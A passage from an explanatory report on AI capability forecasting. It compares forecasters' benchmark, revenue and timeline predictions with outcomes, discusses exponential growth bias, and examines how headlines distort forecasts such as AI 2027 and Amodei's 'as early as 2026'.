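| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert's reference solution. The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks and badly underestimated scores only on Cybench. Some had expected AI companies to avoid publicizing scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks.

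The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast was much too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled in the combined figure.

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty. On revenue, only 58% did. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have given only $19 billion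 even from the correct figure.

They made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

### Todd's comparison and *AI 2027*

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

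Forecasts were far too low on several measures. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI passed it a year early and by September 2026 had nearly reached the 97% he expected in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

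Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he benefits from the conclusion that people expected too little progress. He also decided which of his informal statements counted as forecasts. But he reported his failures openly and relied on published scores that other people can check.

A bigger problem is that Todd made his comparison in October, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Scoring early therefore makes underestimates look more common than they are. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. But this bias can't explain the results on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI beat the forecasts a year before the deadline.

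*AI 2027* has turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers in 2025 thought it absurdly aggressive. Todd cites its authors' August estimate that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario was less accurate in its details. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. The scenario also said the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, which did not happen. AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario in August, but by November Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead. The overall percentage therefore depends a lot on which measures are included and when they are taken.

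### A Millennium Prize problem and a time horizon

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an open problem of that kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

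Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 21 months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They showed that the equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up", or break down at a singularity. Scientific American describes a dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Even if Buckmaster is right, AI produced the solution 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast.

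A median of 2054 leaves some probability for earlier years, so one early result doesn't prove that every respondent was unreasonable. But more optimistic forecasters were also surprised. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 round of the LEAP panel, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), substantial help from AI would also have counted, which makes the event easier to achieve than if AI had to solve the problem alone. If the chance were the same every year, 81% by 2040 would mean about 10% a year, and 30% would mean about 2%. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

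The LEAP panel had a similar surprise within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, the Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours, which was almost 90% of the expected growth, measured in doublings.

The experts' forecast for December was reasonable by the older trend, since it implied a doubling about every seven months. But it is hard to reconcile with their forecast that eight hours would come only in 2030, which would make the next doubling take around three years. They may have trusted the trend for a few months and then fallen back on a general feeling that progress must slow down.

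### Forecasts that were too early

Leaders of AI companies have made the clearest recent mistakes in the other direction, by predicting progress too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Near that deadline, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was far too early for the software industry as a whole, although AI was writing most of the code at several leading labs by 2026. A miss of about a year would fit Todd's rule of thumb.

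Most of the leaders' forecasts of human-level AI can't be judged yet because their dates haven't arrived. Wladawsky-Berger gives the range as 2026 to 2029. The forecasts for 2026 have almost certainly failed under any definition that requires AI to do most office jobs.

Physical tasks have also taken longer than researchers expected. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts with events. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. But they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and Erdil is still predicting laundry-folding robots for 2027. Moving every forecast earlier because of AI's success with code would have made the laundry forecast worse.

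Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or GDP by 2026. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". They deserve some credit, because people who expected AI to master difficult mathematics might easily have expected mass unemployment too. But the forecast was fairly easy to get right, since national employment and output seldom change dramatically in a year or two.

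### From benchmark scores to a date

We can't yet tell whose date for human-level AI to trust from how accurately they forecast benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the AI research benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The two groups disagree partly about how much benchmarks matter. Lifland and Erdil could expect the same score next year and still give very different dates, because Erdil has put high-scoring AI further from doing whole jobs than Lifland has.

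It is also unclear how much to correct a forecast that has been too slow. In August 2025, Todd thought AI would take about five years to nearly complete FrontierMath, and it took a little over one. If the LEAP panel's 24 years to AGI shrank in the same proportion, its median would move from 2050 to about 2031. Forecasts of employment and GDP were roughly right, which would justify no change. Revenue falls between the two. It is better evidence of usefulness than a test score because customers are paying, but they may be buying help for their employees rather than replacements for them.

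LEAP's panelists have changed their minds only a little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey came before the Navier–Stokes result.

Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts predict well when they get quick feedback and badly when they don't. People who forecast benchmarks now get feedback within a year. Todd, for example, says he corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. For human-level AI, the only forecasters who have had such feedback are those whose predicted dates have already passed.

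The history of chess is a good reason for caution about predicted dates and about treating progress on one task as evidence of progress on others. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes a 1957 speech, written with Allen Newell, in which Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some of Simon's colleagues had believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

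Today's models are far more general than Deep Blue, so their scores are better evidence of progress toward human-level AI than a chess rating was. But most of the accurate forecasts and surprises have concerned mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects outside benchmarks so that people can learn to forecast those too. Yearly forecasts of the Remote Labor Index, or of how long AI can run part of a business without help, would test forecasters on something much closer to human-level AI.

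## How news coverage and intuition shape public expectations

People who publish forecasts can compare them with results each year, but most people never write a forecast down. Their expectations of AI come from the news and from a general sense of how fast things change, and both can mislead them.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a short rising series, such as a pollution index over five years, as either numbers or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. In several versions of the experiment, about two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value.

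Wagenaar and Han Timmers summarize these errors in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). If a series grows as e^(bx), where x counts the steps, people continue it roughly as though the exponent were βbx, with β usually below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, a person with a β of 0.2 expects it to grow by about 15% a year, or fourfold in ten years, when it will actually grow 1,024-fold.

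Longer series didn't help, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates. But in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people made much smaller errors when the numbers shrank instead of growing, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. A chart of the falling price of some AI ability might therefore give readers a better sense of the pace of progress than a chart of rising scores.

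Later researchers found the bias in judgments of plant growth, economic growth and personal finance, as Schonger and Sele (2021) recount. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes it as a tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines. An investment of $1,000 at 7% a year grows to about $7,600 in 30 years, but a straight-line estimate gives only $3,100. People make a related mistake about loans. Someone who borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year may think the interest rate is 20%, but it is about 35% because the debt shrinks with every payment.

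Stango and Zinman measured the bias with a question of this kind from a US household survey. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists allowed for many other differences between them. This correlation can't prove that the bias caused the borrowing, but it suggests that the errors matter outside the laboratory.

### Whether teaching people helps

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists study how people perceive exponential growth in a process the public was already following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

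In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, giving figures that were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People could similarly underestimate progress in AI if they think the chatbots of 2023 were nearly as good as today's, even if they don't have a low opinion of either.

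In the second experiment, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the real curve than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. Either the explanation of the bias or the doubling time could have helped, since participants read both.

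In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the total 15 days ahead. One group answered at once. The other had no extra information but worked up to its answer in three-day steps, which made it apply the doubling five times. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and it was more supportive of restrictions.

Earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth had mostly failed. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither instruction nor everyday experience of it improved people's answers. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their participants learned more easily because the virus threatened them and was constantly in the news. In Germany, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* also found that brief educational prompts reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions. If personal danger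 made these lessons work, they might work less well for people who think of AI as remote.

### What would connect the bias to AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying them to AI forecasts is an inference. To test it, researchers could measure people's bias with a neutral problem, such as the growth of a savings account, and check whether more biased people expect slower AI progress than less biased people who know as much about AI. They could then ask a random half of the participants to forecast AI progress in short steps, as Lammers and colleagues did with infections. If that half gave earlier dates than the other half, the bias would be at least part of the reason people give late dates.

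Wagenaar and Sagaria knew the right answer in their experiments because they had chosen the series, but nobody knows whether the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling. A person who gives a late date for human-level AI may be misjudging exponential growth, or may understand it and expect this trend to end. Researchers could distinguish between the two by asking people what would happen *if the trend continued* and, separately, whether they expect it to continue.

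### What the public expects

The LEAP panel includes members of the public as well as experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

The same survey allows a crude check on whether exponential growth bias could explain these dates. The longest such time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and each group forecast what it would be at the end of 2026. The middle two columns below extend each group's trend from those two points, first by steady doubling and then in a straight line.

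| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours by steady doubling | Eight hours by a straight line | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | Spring 2029 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |

Superforecasters' answers were close to a straight-line extrapolation. The public's date is about eight years later than a straight line through its own forecast would give. Even the severe bias in the 1970s experiments, with β at 0.2, would put the eight-hour mark at the end of 2031. The comparison is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the remaining gap is large. Many people probably expect progress to slow sharply, or had never thought about software tasks before the survey and picked a date that sounded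 reasonable.

Anthropic's survey, which Sacher and colleagues published in October 2026, shows a similar gap between the public and people in the industry. US adults were less than half as likely as Anthropic's staff to expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff.

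According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same survey questions in August. The samples are large, but Anthropic ran the survey and sells the technology, so its employees' answers are not a neutral standard for judging the public's.

The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, so ignorance of current models doesn't seem to explain the gap. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, compared with 17.1% for the median employee. Even 5.4% is about twice the usual rate. So most people who give later dates than the industry still expect a great deal from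 AI, at least if Anthropic's model translates their answers correctly.

The public's view of AI's importance hardly changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Its average rating on LEAP's ten-point scale for impact by 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25, much less than the average among experts or superforecasters. The public is also less hopeful. In LEAP, 42% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar gap in surveys from 2024.

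People can worry about AI without expecting human-level AI soon. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A truck driver told the pollsters' reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his interstate day and night, a worry that doesn't depend on expecting human-level AI this decade, or ever.

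### How a forecast turns into a headline

A careful forecast includes a definition, a range of possible years and often a condition, but a headline has room for very little of this. For example, editors could use the 10%, 50% and 90% dates in Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder to write three truthful headlines that seem to be about different forecasters. One could say that AI may replace programmers "as early as 2027", another that a forecaster expects this "around 2032", and a third that it "may not happen until 2085".

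Editors often leave out the definition of AGI. One survey gave a date for machines doing every task and a much later date for machines doing every occupation, but news coverage can present the first as *the* date for AGI and omit the second.

Newspapers are especially likely to misreport revised forecasts, because a change of mind makes a better story than a range of dates. In January 2026 they reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in such stories. Several compared two different kinds of figure and implied that the group had once been confident of 2027, and some treated results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion.

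Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved many times. It was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before he started to move it later. Readers who knew this history would see the January change as a modest correction after a much larger shift toward earlier dates. The Independent's story about a "doom timeline" did at least include his actual view, quoting him as saying "around 2030" with a lot of uncertainty.

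The forecasters are partly to blame. They named their scenario *AI 2027*, and they admit that they didn't display their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the difference to the scenario only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In November 2026 they titled their latest update with the claim that it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". In the text, Lifland and colleagues are more careful and call a superhuman AI researcher only *likely* that year.

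### A January revision that became October's news

On 12 October 2026, the website Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Its opening presents the change as current ("Now he's moved it").

| | Voss's article | Kokotajlo's published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
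| Median when *AI 2027* came out | 2027 | 2028 |
| Median in January 2026 | 2034 | December 2030 |
| Size of the delay | 7 years | Under 3 years |
| Latest change before 12 October | Later | Earlier |

The 2034 date probably came from the website of the group's forecasting model, which at first displayed results from Lifland's settings. A paragraph later, Voss also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, so he or she seems to have mixed up two milestones as well as two forecasters. The group had published its correction nine months before.

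The headline got the direction of the change wrong, which is a worse mistake than getting the number wrong. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. It moved them slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier four weeks after the article appeared. Anyone who relied on the headline would have gone into November believing that the best-known early forecaster was losing confidence.

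Most of the supporting evidence was old too. Voss cites a 2024 remark by François Chollet that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, but leaves out that Chollet shortened his own forecast in 2025. The article also uses the AAAI survey of March 2025, which asked about a method rather than when AGI would arrive.

But Voss also reports in the article that GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to its developer, and that the test's organisers measured only 62.7% with their standard setup. Readers who saw only the developer's figure would have overestimated how well the model adapts to new puzzles.

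### "As early as 2026"

In March 2025 the science website Live Science ran a headline saying that AGI could now arrive "as early as 2026", though it added that not all scientists agreed. The same phrase appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in October 2024.

Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He preferred this term to AGI, which he found imprecise. He used it to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each much faster than a human. He gave no probability for 2026 and no median date.

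"As early as" refers to the early edge of a forecast, so the claim is true whether the forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and no outcome could prove it wrong. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI can prove important theorems, as Amodei's definition requires, but it can't reliably do most office jobs over days or weeks. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by New Year, Amodei can fairly say that he never promised it would, but readers who took the headline as a prediction will remember it as a failed one. A headline such as "AI company's chief sees a chance of powerful AI by 2026, or much later" would have been duller but much harder to misunderstand.

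### Who gets quoted

The choice of 2026 also shows how easily an industry leader's date can frame a news story. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

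An earlier study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, found that coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI had become more common. Horvitz worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in how people saw AI. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and political and business reporters have since joined technology writers in covering AI. The findings are good evidence that industry had a large share of the coverage in 2018, but weak evidence about coverage today. Neither study measured whether news stories gave earlier dates for human-level AI than experts did.

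*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' views with the public debate. The team wrote to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats, but the survey did not ask researchers whether they agree.

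The main evidence comes from researchers' answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Hype (5%) and existential risk (3%) were less common. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the debate suggests.

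The 3% is low partly because of how the team sorted the answers. Worries about alignment and control, disempowerment, superintelligent systems and general safety each had their own category. Together with existential risk, they add up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use, though the real total may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category. A researcher could also put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, as the median respondent did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and still name misinformation as their *greatest* worry.

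The response rate was 7.6%, about half that of the AI Impacts survey, and the answers are more than two years old. Among the researchers who responded, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable, compared with 10% of those who didn't. A journalist who calls one researcher from each group may hear different accounts of whether the news exaggerates, and a story that quotes only company leaders leaves out the views of about half the field.

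Researchers and the British public agreed about risks more than O'Donovan and colleagues had expected. Both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest among possible harms. They differed much more on benefits. In a 2023 British survey, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The public's figure would be hard to explain if news coverage had simply passed on the industry's enthusiasm and readers had believed it.

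### Hype or delay

Critics say news coverage exaggerates AI's progress, while forecasters who expect human-level AI soon say it lags behind that progress. These criticisms mostly concern different things. Coverage based on company announcements tends to exaggerate what a new product does for its users, and a forecast such as 2026 gets attention because it is extreme. But measurements of AI's abilities now go out of date faster than many articles do. When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart, an article that had correctly quoted the longest 80% time horizon the day before was off by a factor of two.

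On the timing of human-level AI, the evidence better supports the claim that news coverage lags behind progress than the claim that it exaggerates. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low since 2024. The public also expects AI to reach given time horizons later than experts do, and the experts were themselves too cautious. If people mainly absorbed exaggerated dates from the news, they should expect these advances sooner than experts do. This doesn't prove that slow reporting caused the public's late dates, which may also come from using mediocre AI at work or from a sensible distrust of sales claims.

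Exaggeration could also cause some of the delay. People who read that AGI might come in 2026, and then see that it hasn't, have a reason to ignore the next early date, even if much better evidence supports it. Psychologists could test this by showing some participants a list of failed early forecasts before giving everyone the evidence from 2026, then comparing how far each group moves its dates.
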